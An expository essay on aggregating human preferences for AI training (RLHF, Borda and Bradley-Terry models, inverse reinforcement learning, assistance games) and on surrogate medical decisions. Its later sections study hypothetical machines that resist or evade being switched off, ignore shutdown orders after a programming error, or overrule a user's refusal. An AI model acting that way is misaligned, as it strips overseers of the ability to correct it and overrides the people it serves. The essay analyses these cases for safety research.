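B may still be a reasonable choice, since every rater ranked it first or second, while 40% put A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability, with the risk that bland answers beat distinctive ones. The trouble is that the result also depends on decisions that have nothing to do with what people want:

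- If the developer drops C, which is nobody's favourite, A wins. Arrow's second condition rules out this kind of reversal.
- If C makes up less than a fifth of the responses sampled for comparison, A also comes first. Including several rewordings of C could push it over that threshold.
- If the developer replaces the raters' divided judgements with the majority's choice before fitting, as Halpern and colleagues say many do, A wins again.

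A larger data set wouldn't solve this. In an example from Shirali and colleagues with unlimited data and two equally common types of user, raising one response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two comes first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that every training objective of this kind is also a rule for making collective decisions. Under such a rule, raters can have a reason to misreport their preferences, as voters do. In the earlier example, the 60% would get A if they claimed to like B least.

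### How much people care

So far the example has included only rankings. The next table adds how much each response is worth to the two groups, on a scale that we assume they share.

| | First group (60%) | Second group (40%) | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | A 10, B 9, C 0 | B 10, C 9, A 0 | 6 | 9.4 |
| Case 2 | A 10, B 1, C 0 | B 2, C 1, A 0 | 6 | 1.4 |

In case 1, B is a good compromise. In case 2, the first group loses a great deal if it gets B, and the second group hardly cares. Yet if raters always mark the response they prefer, both cases produce the same comparisons, so the reward model ranks B first in both. In case 2, that ranking goes against both the majority's preference and the average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

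Real raters make mistakes, probably more often when the choice is close, so the percentages carry some information about strength of preference. But they don't carry enough to determine which option is better on average. If everyone prefers A to B by 0.4 points and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, A wins 60% of the comparisons. A also wins 60% if 63% of people prefer A by 3 points and 37% prefer B by 10, even though B is then better by 1.8 points on average. Shirali and colleagues extend the impossibility result to any continuous choice model, provided that the data don't show who made which judgement.

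Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from well-off families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns in training to mention it less. The majority gains a little convenience, while some poorer students don't find out how they could afford college.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the problem doesn't arise if disagreement is like random noise that affects every response in the same way. The fitted order then matches the order of average utilities. Disagreement may be roughly like this when raters judge whether a summary is clear. This is much less likely for the Pell Grant, where people disagree because they have different amounts of money.

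They also propose detecting disagreement by training a reward model to give each response a range of possible scores. They tested this on Anthropic's older data, in which some raters judged responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both sets preferred a harmful response to a safe one on 25% of *jailbreak* prompts, which are designed to trick a system into misbehaving. Ranking responses by the low end of their range cut this to 13%, and accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. But favouring the low end gives extra weight to whoever objects most, which is another way of weighing people against each other.

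### Asking people for more

Some researchers have recently tried to recover strength of preference by collecting more information. Shirali and colleagues divide people into types with different preferences and aim for the highest average score across types. They show that only a weighted sum of the types' scores gives a ranking that doesn't depend on arbitrary constants, since comparisons can't determine a person's zero point. This rules out multiplying people's scores or maximising the score of whoever is worst off. They weight people equally by default because they think unequal weights would need strong justification.

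Shirali and colleagues' methods need more than anonymous judgements. Two judgements from the same person allow a partial correction to DPO. To get an exact answer, they collect a judgement from every type on every pair of responses and train only on the pairs where all types agree. Suppose that one type prefers A to B by 2 points and the other prefers B by 1. By the Bradley-Terry formula, both types will choose A about 2.7 times as often as both choose B. That ratio corresponds to a gap of 1 point in favour of A, which is the sum of the two types' preferences (2 − 1). Discarding every disagreement is wasteful, but Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, no direct method of this kind can use the disagreements and still be exact. They suggest fitting a separate reward model to each type and averaging the scores.

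The scale in this work comes from the choice model. Every type follows the same formula, so anyone with a preference of 4.6 points, for example, chooses the preferred response 99% of the time. Someone who chooses consistently therefore has more influence on the average than someone who wavers. That is fair if Ben wavers because he hardly cares, but not if he wavers because he is tired or finds the question confusing. The data don't show which explanation is right, so treating consistency as strength of feeling is an imputed comparison.

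Wojtowicz and colleagues ask for enough choices from each person to estimate that person's preferences. They describe responses by a set of features, and a person by how much she values each one. The *impact* of an AI system is how much more of each feature it delivers than choosing responses at random would. Suppose a system's impact is 0.2 on clear recommendations and 0.1 on detail. Ana, who values these at 3 and −1, gains 0.5, while Ben, who values them at −1 and 2, gains nothing. The designer can then choose among possible impacts directly, instead of adjusting a model and seeing how that affects people.

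The designer can use these estimates to maximise a weighted total, but can also guarantee that nobody ends up worse off than under random choice. The guarantee compares each person only with herself, so it doesn't require weighing one person's gains against another's losses. On a data set of choices between AI responses by 2,387 people, both maximising the total and RLHF left some people worse off than random choice would have. Protecting everyone lowered the average, largely because it meant accommodating the preferences of a small number of people.

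Another option in the paper is to settle each question as one randomly chosen person would. This doesn't require comparing how strongly people feel, and nobody gains by lying. But the outcome can be very bad when a few people care intensely and most people mildly prefer the opposite. Maximising the total avoids this problem, but it depends on the scale from the choice model and on weights set by the designer. Wojtowicz and colleagues say that who should make such choices is a question of governance, which they leave open.

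Other researchers don't use strength of preference. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, ask each person to rank the responses, and require the reward model's scores to respect every unanimous preference and, where possible, every majority preference. Simple reward models can fail even the first requirement. For example, a simple model that scores responses only by length can put the shortest or the longest first, but never the medium one, even if everyone likes that best.

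Nasipuri and colleagues therefore allow a separate correction to each response's score and look for the smallest total correction that meets the requirements. When majorities form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, they drop some majority requirements but keep all the unanimous ones. New responses have no corrections, so they also developed a version that improves the part of the model that applies to new responses. On one data set, this version broke 16% fewer requirements than an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit.

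This method counts only who prefers what, so it doesn't assume a common scale of feeling, but it always puts A first in the A, B, C example. That is right in case 2, but in case 1 a compromise would be far better on average. Halpern and colleagues describe *Nash learning from human feedback*, which looks for a system that no other system would beat in a vote. It also picks A. Among methods that use anonymous comparisons, Nash learning has the best possible worst-case guarantee for average welfare, but the guarantee assumes that everyone's values lie between 0 and 1, which limits how much any one person can have at stake.

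### Equal votes as a convention

Perhaps a common scale can be a public rule about how much say each person has, rather than an estimate of how much each person cares. When seven colleagues vote on a flight, each has one vote, and nobody concludes that all seven care equally. Robbins noted that Western democracies assume for some purposes, such as taxation, that people in similar circumstances are capable of equal satisfaction. He thought this assumption was convenient but impossible to prove, and called it conventional.

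The reply works well for an actual vote, where the colleagues' reports determine the outcome. The organiser has made a judgement about fairness but hasn't had to attribute a value to anyone.

This works less well for a weighted sum. "Count everyone equally" leaves open whether to treat one of Ben's points as equal to one of Ana's, or to treat the distance between his worst and best options as equal to the distance between hers. A convention could settle that too, but people would have to know about it, and they might well object if it gave a person less weight for answering inconsistently.

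RLHF as usually practiced is even further from a public convention. Whether A or B won depended not only on giving each rater an equal say, but also on which responses the developer sampled and how it processed the labels. As Wojtowicz and colleagues observe, a developer already sets people's weights when it chooses the raters. Even if every rater had agreed to an equal vote, the reward model's scores for new responses would still be estimates.

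A developer could get closer to a real vote by asking users to decide a specific default, such as whether the admissions chatbot mentions grants, and publishing the options and the counting rule beforehand. A well-off majority might still vote to leave grants out. To overrule them for the sake of the poorer students, someone would have to judge that those students have more at stake, which isn't hard in this case. When the same answer doesn't have to apply to everyone, the chatbot can avoid comparing students' stakes by asking each student whether she wants to hear about grants.

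## Inferring interests from behaviour, and asking when unsure

Asking each student about grants takes one question. An assistant that makes hundreds of small decisions for Ana can't ask about them all, but it can look at what she has done before. Even if she took the 5 a.m. flight on all three of her recorded trips, she may not prefer early flights. Her employer may have booked them, as already mentioned, or she may have clicked the top result without noticing the time.

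More data would help. A trip that Ana paid for herself would test the employer explanation, and a list with the noon flight at the top would test whether she reads the times. But a harder problem would remain even if the assistant knew what Ana would do in every possible situation.

### Separating wants from mistakes

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the general name for methods that work backwards from what someone does to what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a limit on these methods. They describe a person by a *reward function*, which gives a number to each action in each situation according to how much she values it, and a *planner*, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all her biases and slips. An observer sees only the two combined:

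behaviour = planner(reward function)

They let the observer know the person's behaviour completely, then show that any reward function at all will fit it, given a suitable planner. Here are three accounts of Ana that predict the same bookings in every situation:

| What Ana values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Exactly the things she does | She picks the best option |
| Nothing | She follows fixed habits |
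| The opposite of the things she does | She picks the worst option |

No further bookings could show which of these accounts is right, and an assistant that acts on the wrong one could do a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result showing that, whatever the assistant does, its loss will be at least half the largest possible loss under some reward function that fits her behaviour. They compare the problem to Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

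Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest account, as scientists do, doesn't help when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the account. Given a program for Ana's behaviour, each account in the table takes only a few more lines. A realistic account would be much longer, because it would have to specify how far each bias distorts each choice. For example, its planner would have to include details like those in one experiment they cite, where the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Reversing both the values and the planner in a realistic account would also give an account of about the same length in which Ana wants the opposite.

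The proof that the strange accounts are simple assumes a reasonable programming language. The claim that realistic accounts are longer is only a conjecture, though the arguments for it are good.

The result matters more where sensible people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Nobody thinks that Ana always picks the flight she hates most, but suppose she pays $20 on every trip for cancellation insurance that pays out $8 on average. If the designer assumes that she knows the odds, the assistant will infer that she dreads being stranded and keep buying the insurance. If the designer assumes that people exaggerate small risks, the assistant will infer that she is making a mistake and stop buying it. Both assumptions predict her next purchase equally well.

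### Assumptions in place of data

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a designer has to add *normative assumptions* about what people probably value and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The usual one is *noisy rationality*, the assumption that people tend to choose what is better for them and err more often when less is at stake. The Bradley-Terry formula is one form of this assumption. Inference based on noisy rationality works badly when someone keeps making the same mistake, because it treats the repetition as evidence that she wants the result. Some researchers have therefore included particular biases, such as short-sightedness, in their models and inferred a person's biases and preferences together.

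Armstrong is more optimistic than the theorem might suggest, and calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". His follow-up post, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, describes a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet. She may want money and expect to win, or be in love with Bob and expect to lose. We could normally find out by watching how she responds when he flirts with her, but only because we already assume a lot about how people in love behave. People share many of these assumptions, and mostly agree about who is angry or too drunk to think clearly. Armstrong wants to extract the shared assumptions and give them to the machine.

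In the comments, one critic objected that finding out how people interpret each other is just as hard as finding out what they want. Armstrong agreed that it is no easier, but didn't think either problem was insoluble. He would look at people's mental models as well as their behaviour, to find which outcomes those models label as better or worse. Two people who act identically could then have different preferences. The critic doubted that neuroscience could do this within ten years, and added that someone would still have to decide which labels count as the person's own. For example, when Ana imagines how Ben feels about the dawn flight, her brain contains a model of his preferences as well as hers.

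Shared assumptions are probably good enough for a lot of everyday help. Ana's friends rely on them when they book a restaurant for her, and the theorem applies to her friends as much as to a machine. But the assumptions are still other people's judgements about Ana. Asking her which of her choices were mistakes wouldn't remove the difficulty, because her answer could change. In experiments cited by Armstrong and Mindermann, people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument.

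The theorem also covers what people say. Ana's answer, "noon", is behaviour too, and it is consistent with a planner that makes her say the opposite of what she wants. So an assistant that treats her answer as evidence of what she wants needs a theory of when she is wrong, even if the answer is clear. An assistant that must book whatever she names only needs to understand her words.

### Teaching people to answer as the formula expects

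Researchers usually improve a choice model by adjusting its formula to match people's answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead tried to get people to answer the way the formula predicts.

Their participants learned a simple game in which a vehicle moves around a grid. Each move costs 1 point, a coin is worth 1 point, and reaching the destination is worth 50. The participants then compared pairs of short paths and said which they preferred. The researchers wanted their answers to follow one of two choice models:

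- *partial return*, which compares the points collected along each path;
- *regret*, which compares how far the decisions along each path fell short of the best ones available.

Suppose one path makes three moves away from the destination and picks up a coin, for −2 points, while another makes three moves towards the destination and picks up nothing, for −3. The coin path's partial return is 1 point higher, so the partial return model, with the usual formula, predicts that 73% of people will prefer that path. But the coin path wastes six moves, three out and three back, to gain one coin, so it falls 5 points short of the best play. The regret model therefore predicts that fewer than 1% of people will prefer it. If a developer assumes one model while people follow the other, the learned scores can be badly wrong.

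The researchers tried three ways of influencing the answers. In the first, they displayed each path's partial return or regret beside it, without telling people to use the number. In the second, they trained people to calculate one of the two quantities, with practice and feedback. In the third, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. The table shows whether the answers fitted the intended model better than a control group's answers did.

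| Intervention | People per group | Closer to partial return? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changing the question | 9 | Slightly | Not significantly |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out. The control group's answers were already fairly close to the regret model, which also left less room for improvement. In a version of the game with random outcomes, a question designed to encourage a third model of choice instead moved people's answers significantly towards the regret model.

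The researchers also used the answers to learn the game's scoring rule, then tested whether a vehicle following the learned rule would play almost perfectly. In most cases, near-perfect play was more common when the researchers had influenced the answers. The clearest exception was training people to use partial return in the original game, which made the learned rule worse.

These answers may measure the researchers' evaluations rather than the participants'. The researchers taught everyone the scoring rule before asking for preferences, so they supplied the "true" values. This let them check the results, and the study shows that people can express assigned values in a form that an algorithm handles well. The researchers say they want to change only how people express their values, not the values themselves. That seems possible, just as a doctor can teach a patient to use a pain scale without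 changing the pain.

But the choice of question also determines which part of a person's evaluation gets recorded. In the paper's lottery example, partial return captures that winning is better than losing, while regret captures that buying the ticket was a bad idea. Ana might likewise say that her dawn flight went well and that booking it was foolish. If a developer trains her to answer only one of those questions, her answers will be more consistent, but they will leave out something she cares about.

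### Clicks and satisfaction

Recommendation systems face the same problem with much less feedback from users, because few people rate what they watch. A click doesn't show whether someone liked what they found. A person may click on a news story because of its headline and feel worse after reading it. *MTRec* (2025) therefore tries to infer a *mental reward*, the private satisfaction that follows each action, and uses it to adjust the recommendations.

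One system uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer people's interests from their behaviour. If somebody clicks on a story and then avoids the topic, the model can infer that they disliked the story. Since the same video may please a person one day and bore them another, the model estimates a range of possible rewards for each action instead of a single number. In a seven-day trial on a commercial short-video platform, average viewing time rose by 7%.

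Using what people do next is better than counting clicks, but *MTRec* can infer satisfaction from behaviour only by assuming that users maximise their total mental reward over time. This assumption is normative, and it is doubtful for short videos. It would make a user who keeps watching until 2 a.m. appear to be enjoying herself, even if she regrets it every morning.

The 7% increase in viewing time doesn't settle what users really wanted either, because viewing time is also behaviour. People may have watched more because they liked the videos more, or because they found it harder to stop. The researchers rejected the idea that a click reveals what a user really wants, but they reported success in minutes watched. Asking a sample of users the next day whether they were glad they had watched would be better evidence, though their answers would also contain errors.

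### Machines that don't know the goal

All these methods produce an estimate, and a system could act on it as though it were correct. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed that the machine should instead take its own uncertainty into account. In their setup, which researchers now usually call an *assistance game*, a person and a machine act in the same environment. Both succeed to the extent that the person gets what she values, but at the start only she knows what that is. The best strategies can then involve the person teaching the machine and the machine looking for opportunities to learn.

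*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a small game of this kind to find out when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can carry out an action at once, propose it and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person can allow the action or switch the robot off.

A version for Ana's assistant is easy to work out. The airline is holding a noon seat for her, which we count as 0. The assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that the early flight is worth 40 points more to her than the noon flight, and a 40% chance that it is worth 50 points less. If it books the early flight without asking, the average result is

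0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 50 = 4

If it asks, and Ana knows her own mind, she takes the early flight only when it is better for her:

0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 0 = 24

Asking is therefore worth 20 points, and the assistant should ask if interrupting her does less than 20 points of harm. The gain comes entirely from the bad bookings that her answer prevents.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always chooses correctly and asking has no downside, a robot that waits for the person's decision never does worse than one that acts without asking. Waiting does better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would turn out well or badly. The robot then has a reason to keep its off switch working, although nobody has told it to value the switch.

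The result holds only if the person's choice is connected to what is good for her. If Ana answered by tossing a coin, asking would yield 2 points on average, half of what the assistant would get by booking the early flight without asking.

### How confidence reduces the value of asking

Now suppose the assistant becomes more confident that the early flight suits Ana, while the stakes stay the same. The last column shows how often she could choose wrongly before asking her stopped being worthwhile, even if the question were no bother to her. These figures hold if she is equally likely to choose wrongly whichever flight suits her, and if the assistant does what she says.

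| Probability that early is better | Book early unasked | Ask, if she is always right | Most that asking is worth | Highest error rate at which free asking pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 24 | 20 | 45% |
| 80% | 22 | 32 | 10 | 24% |
| 95% | 35.5 | 38 | 2.5 | 6% |
| 99% | 39.1 | 39.6 | 0.5 | 1% |

At 95%, if Ana errs with probability *e*, asking yields 0.95 × (1 − *e*) × 40 − 0.05 × *e* × 50, or 38 − 40.5*e*. This falls below 35.5 once *e* is more than about 6%.

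The assistant could instead ask and reserve the right to overrule her, but the same limit would apply. Suppose it thinks she is wrong 10% of the time. If she refuses the early flight, Bayes' rule still gives a 68% chance that the flight is better for her. Booking it anyway is worth about 11 points on average, so the assistant would ignore her refusal. Above the 6% limit, it does best either by not asking or by asking and ignoring the answer.

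In this calculation, the assistant treats Ana's answer as evidence and gives it less weight as it becomes more confident, whether or not that confidence is justified. The 95% might come from years of well-understood choices or from a few trips on which her employer picked the flight. In both cases, the assistant would conclude that her answer was hardly worth having.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general formula for a robot whose beliefs about an action's value follow a bell curve:

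value of waiting = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × chance of a correction

Here μ is the robot's average estimate of the action's value, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures the robot's uncertainty. *Responsiveness* is how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value to her rises. A *correction* is a choice she makes that overrides the robot's best guess. Waiting is worth more when the robot is unsure and the person's choices track her interests, and less when the robot's best guess looks clearly good or clearly bad and she is likely to override it.

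Sometimes this gives the right answer. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch, because the car's task is already clear and the toddler can't judge how it is driving.

A designer might try to make a machine more deferential by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. The researchers found that this makes the machine less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also stresses the need for balance, because a robot that is too certain has less reason to let an irrational person switch it off, while one that is too uncertain is too inefficient to help her. An assistant that assumed nothing about Ana would save her little work, because it would ask her about every flight.

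### When there is nothing left to learn

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their game is limited because the robot can learn about the person's values only by waiting for her decision. If it had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have made this into a general objection called the problem of *fully updated deference*. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute about it between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the off-switch game.

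The post describes a powerful machine with three equally likely theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer reaches for the off switch. The machine infers that people don't want blue paperclips. If it now guesses between the other two theories, it has only an even chance of being right. So far, its uncertainty leads it to let the programmer switch it off, because people will then go on to pursue whatever they do want, which may well be better than a guess.

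But the machine can also resist being switched off, find out which theory is right, and then fill the world with red paperclips. It rates this above being switched off, so if it expects to learn the answer later, it has a reason to resist now. The people want none of the three things, but the machine can't discover this because none of its theories allows for it.

The same thing could happen to Ana's assistant on a smaller scale. Suppose its model explains her choices by price, sleep and arrival time, but she avoids dawn flights because a car accident left her afraid of driving in the dark. After fifty trips, the assistant has attributed every refusal to her love of sleep and is very sure how much she values it. It then books a dawn flight on a day when she can nap afterwards. When she protests, it treats the protest as one of the occasional errors its choice model predicts.

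### When the model itself is faulty

A machine can also be wrong from the start because of a programming error. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, worked through several cases of this kind. (*Corrigible* machines let people correct them or shut them down.)

In Carey's basic case, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which value is correct and gives the robot orders. There is a 90% chance that the programmers described her values correctly. In the other 10% of cases, they made a sign error, and the robot counts the −50 outcome as +54. It then values the risky action at 2 or more, so it takes that action whatever she orders. The −50 outcome therefore happens 5% of the time and lowers the average result by 2.5, which is more than the robot adds when it works properly.

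Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot calculates no benefit from stopping. Carey then supposes that the programmers force the robot to shut down whenever the person orders it to. She can now order the safe action, then shut the robot down if it has taken the risky path instead. She gets 1 when the robot works and 0 when it doesn't, or 0.9 on average.

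Even the forced shutdown fails if the robot can find a route that avoids the switch. The designers could reward it for shutting down, but if the reward is large, it will shut down even when it is working properly. They could instead match the reward to what the robot would expect from carrying on. Then even a trivial benefit from avoiding the switch, such as reusing its parts, would make the robot avoid it.

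Carey also considers a test that other researchers proposed, in which the machine obeys orders for a trial period and acts independently afterwards only if its model has predicted those orders well. The test can fail if the machine confuses two actions. Suppose Ana's assistant records the 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. flights both as "6:00". She picks the evening flight ten times in a row, and the assistant predicts "6:00" correctly every time. It passes the test and starts booking her on the morning flight.

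Carey prefers a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that can override everything else the system does. The system should also have no incentive to remove or evade the module. Carey thinks such a system is feasible within an assistance game, but doesn't build one.

### Replies to the objection

According to *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, Russell's main reply is that a well-designed machine would never become certain of something so wrong. The paperclip story could happen only if the designer gave zero probability to everything else people might want. A machine that allows for many more possibilities will act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Russell also argues that writing a rule for learning values is much easier than writing down the values, just as writing a square-root algorithm is easier than guessing the square root of a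 trillion-digit number.

He adds that a small error in the machine's best theory might not matter. If acting on the theory still gives people at least 99.9% of what they could have had, they will probably be much better off than without the machine.

Yudkowsky agrees that learning values is an improvement on writing them down. But he points out that a machine stops investigating when more evidence isn't worth the trouble of collecting, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects any learning rule people can currently state to end up far from human values. He also says that even a perfect rule would remove the need to correct the machine without making it accept correction.

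The post suggests that the main question is whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that it can't correct. The result about planners and reward functions gives Yudkowsky some support, because if the designer's assumption about human error is wrong, observing more behaviour won't necessarily expose it. But the result doesn't show that the remaining error must be disastrous, and people often help each other quite well with imperfect theories of what others want.

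Russell's 99.9% figure assumes the point in dispute, because it measures how well people do after the machine has pursued its theory as far as it can. Experiments on over-optimisation in RLHF suggest that two scoring rules can give similar scores in ordinary cases but different ones once a system searches hard for high scores. So it may be hard to tell beforehand whether an error is harmless.

*Human Control* (2023) identifies conditions under which a system in an assistance game is sure to shut down when it should. The system must be able to work out the person's values from what it observes, control its own shutdown, and know everything else she has observed. She must also never ask it to shut down unnecessarily. Systems that don't meet these conditions might still behave well. But a system that knew her values and everything she had seen could usually work out whether to stop without being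 asked. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the system lacks this knowledge, which is when people would most want an off switch.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a disagreement about whether this kind of behaviour is desirable or a flaw. It is useful when Ana misreads 5 a.m. as 5 p.m. and the assistant doesn't simply obey, but harmful when the assistant has made the mistake. The assistant's calculation can be the same in both cases, so it can't reliably tell them apart by checking how confident it is.

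A designer who worries about this can give Ana a veto that doesn't depend on the calculation, treating her approval as a right rather than as evidence. This is close to Carey's verified module. Ana will sometimes veto a flight she would have liked, but that seems a minor drawback. In the case of the toddler in the car, someone other than the toddler should hold the veto.

### Larger games and better questions

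*AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that most earlier work on assistance games used about ten possible goals or fewer, in small grid worlds where people wanted things like lemons or gemstones. Its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, which is meant to be closer to the variety of things people want from a real assistant.

With that many possible goals, asking can't replace inference. If all the goals were equally likely, identifying a person's goal would take more than 1,300 yes-or-no questions, even if she never made a mistake. An assistant has to guess most of the goal from what she does and ask only about the parts that affect its choice. For example, asking whether Ana prefers an aisle seat won't help it choose between two flights that both have one.

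In an assistance game, the person can also choose her words with the assistant's beliefs in mind. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the usual assumption that both players know what the robot believed at the start, so the person can work out what it will conclude from each possible action. If Ana knew that her assistant was 95% sure she liked early flights, she might say "never book anything before nine" instead of the mild "noon, please" that would otherwise have been enough. Real users seldom know what their assistant believes about them, so they can't tell how emphatic they need to be.

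Today's language models don't normally carry out this calculation explicitly. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* says the way developers train modern systems has no natural place for this sort of uncertainty. Russell replied that this applies only to systems based on deep learning, and that future designs might combine deep learning with more programmable methods. A language model can still ask questions, but how often it asks depends on what its training rewarded.

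Ordinary RLHF may not reward questions enough. A rater who compares two single replies sees that one answers the request and the other asks a question, but she doesn't see the better flight that the question would have led to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, developers have not yet widely used multi-turn conversations in this kind of training. If that is right, models may learn to guess when a question would have been worth the interruption. A developer could correct for this by having raters judge the whole conversation, including the booking at the end.

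Shimizu and colleagues found that shopping agents overstepped, which fits this explanation, but their experiments didn't test the cause. They also measured how well agents judge whether to ask for permission, which is a different skill from asking a useful question about what someone wants.

The answer to one question can also help with later decisions. If Ana will face the same choice on ten trips, asking "which flight?" is worth up to 20 points on the first trip. Asking whether she minds early mornings in general could be worth up to 200 if her answer holds for all ten. But on each later trip, the assistant has to judge whether that answer still applies, for example when she is travelling with a small child.

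Participants in both the shopping experiments and Lin and colleagues' flight-booking game were playing assigned roles, so the results can't show how well asking questions works for real users. A player given a list of weights doesn't need to work out what she wants, and she doesn't have to take the flight. A more direct test would randomly assign people booking their own trips to assistants that ask questions more or less often, then ask them after the trip about the flight and the interruptions.

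## Predicting a person's judgement instead of asking

Ana can tell researchers afterwards whether her assistant booked the right flight, but doctors often have to make decisions for patients who will never be able to answer. A chooser in that position can try to predict what the particular patient would have said. The prediction is still an imputed estimate, but researchers can test the same method on people who can answer and count how often it is right. Estimates of someone's interests are much harder to test this way.

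Lichtenstein and Wagenaar (1983), in *Societal vs. individual decision-making*, asked why the decisions people make for others differ from what those others prefer, and how to address the difference. Medical researchers have measured the size of this difference for decades.

### Deciding as the patient would have

When a patient can't decide, doctors in many countries turn to a *surrogate*, usually a close relative. Under the *substituted judgement* standard, the surrogate has to choose what the patient would have chosen, even if the surrogate would prefer something else. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the standard into a counterfactual question and a moral claim. The question is what the patient would have decided in these circumstances if she had been able to. The claim is that the right decision is the one she would have made.

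*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would have wanted this to continue.

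*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler, covered 16 studies of how accurately surrogates predict patients' treatment choices. The studies included 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations, such as if their heart stopped while they were in a coma after a stroke, and their surrogates separately predicted their answers. Across 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired answers, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy.

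The finding about discussion may be too pessimistic. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, includes two studies from the 1990s in which surrogates did better after a conversation about the patient's preferences or values. Median agreement in that review was 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%.

Percentages like these are hard to interpret without knowing how many patients wanted the treatment. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, surrogates predicted patients' choices with 76.5% accuracy overall. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, they were right 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so guessing "yes" every time would have been 97.5% accurate. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused it. *Kappa*, which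 is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.18 for this choice and slightly below 0 for a choice about joining a trial.

People's wishes also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review that found most patients' end-of-life preferences stay stable, but about 30% change unpredictably. A surrogate who remembers exactly what a patient said five years ago could still be wrong about what the patient wants now.

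### From similar patients to the patient's own words

A year after the review, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) compared surrogates with a simple rule that used no information about the individual patient. The rule predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. On the same scenarios, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. Both figures are well above the review's 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.

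Two methods can be equally accurate but make very different mistakes. Shalowitz and colleagues cite a survey in which 75% of American adults said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. If 200 patients in such a coma had the same preferences, 150 would refuse treatment and 50 would want it. The table compares the rule with surrogates who are right 70% of the time about each group.

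| | Right | Treated against their wishes | Denied treatment they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | 150 | 0 | 50 |
| Surrogates | 140 | 45 | 15 |

The rule makes fewer mistakes, but it is wrong about everyone in the minority. Whether it is better depends on how bad it is to let someone die who wanted to live, compared with keeping someone alive who didn't want to be.

In 2014, Annette Rid and Wendler proposed a more detailed *patient preference predictor*. As Funer and Hempeler (2026) explain in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, it would begin with a large survey in which people report their age, religion, education, health, values and relevant experiences, and say what treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then estimate the probability that an incapacitated patient would want a treatment, based on the answers of people like her. For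 S, it might find that most young women of her background would want the feeding to stop.

Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised successor, the P4, a language model fine-tuned on material by or about the patient, such as emails, health records, questionnaires and past treatment decisions. It might predict that S, unlike most women her age, would want the feeding to continue. It would also estimate how strong her preference was and how she would have wanted others to make the decision. The P4 resembles the single-user reward models discussed earlier, except that S can't correct it.

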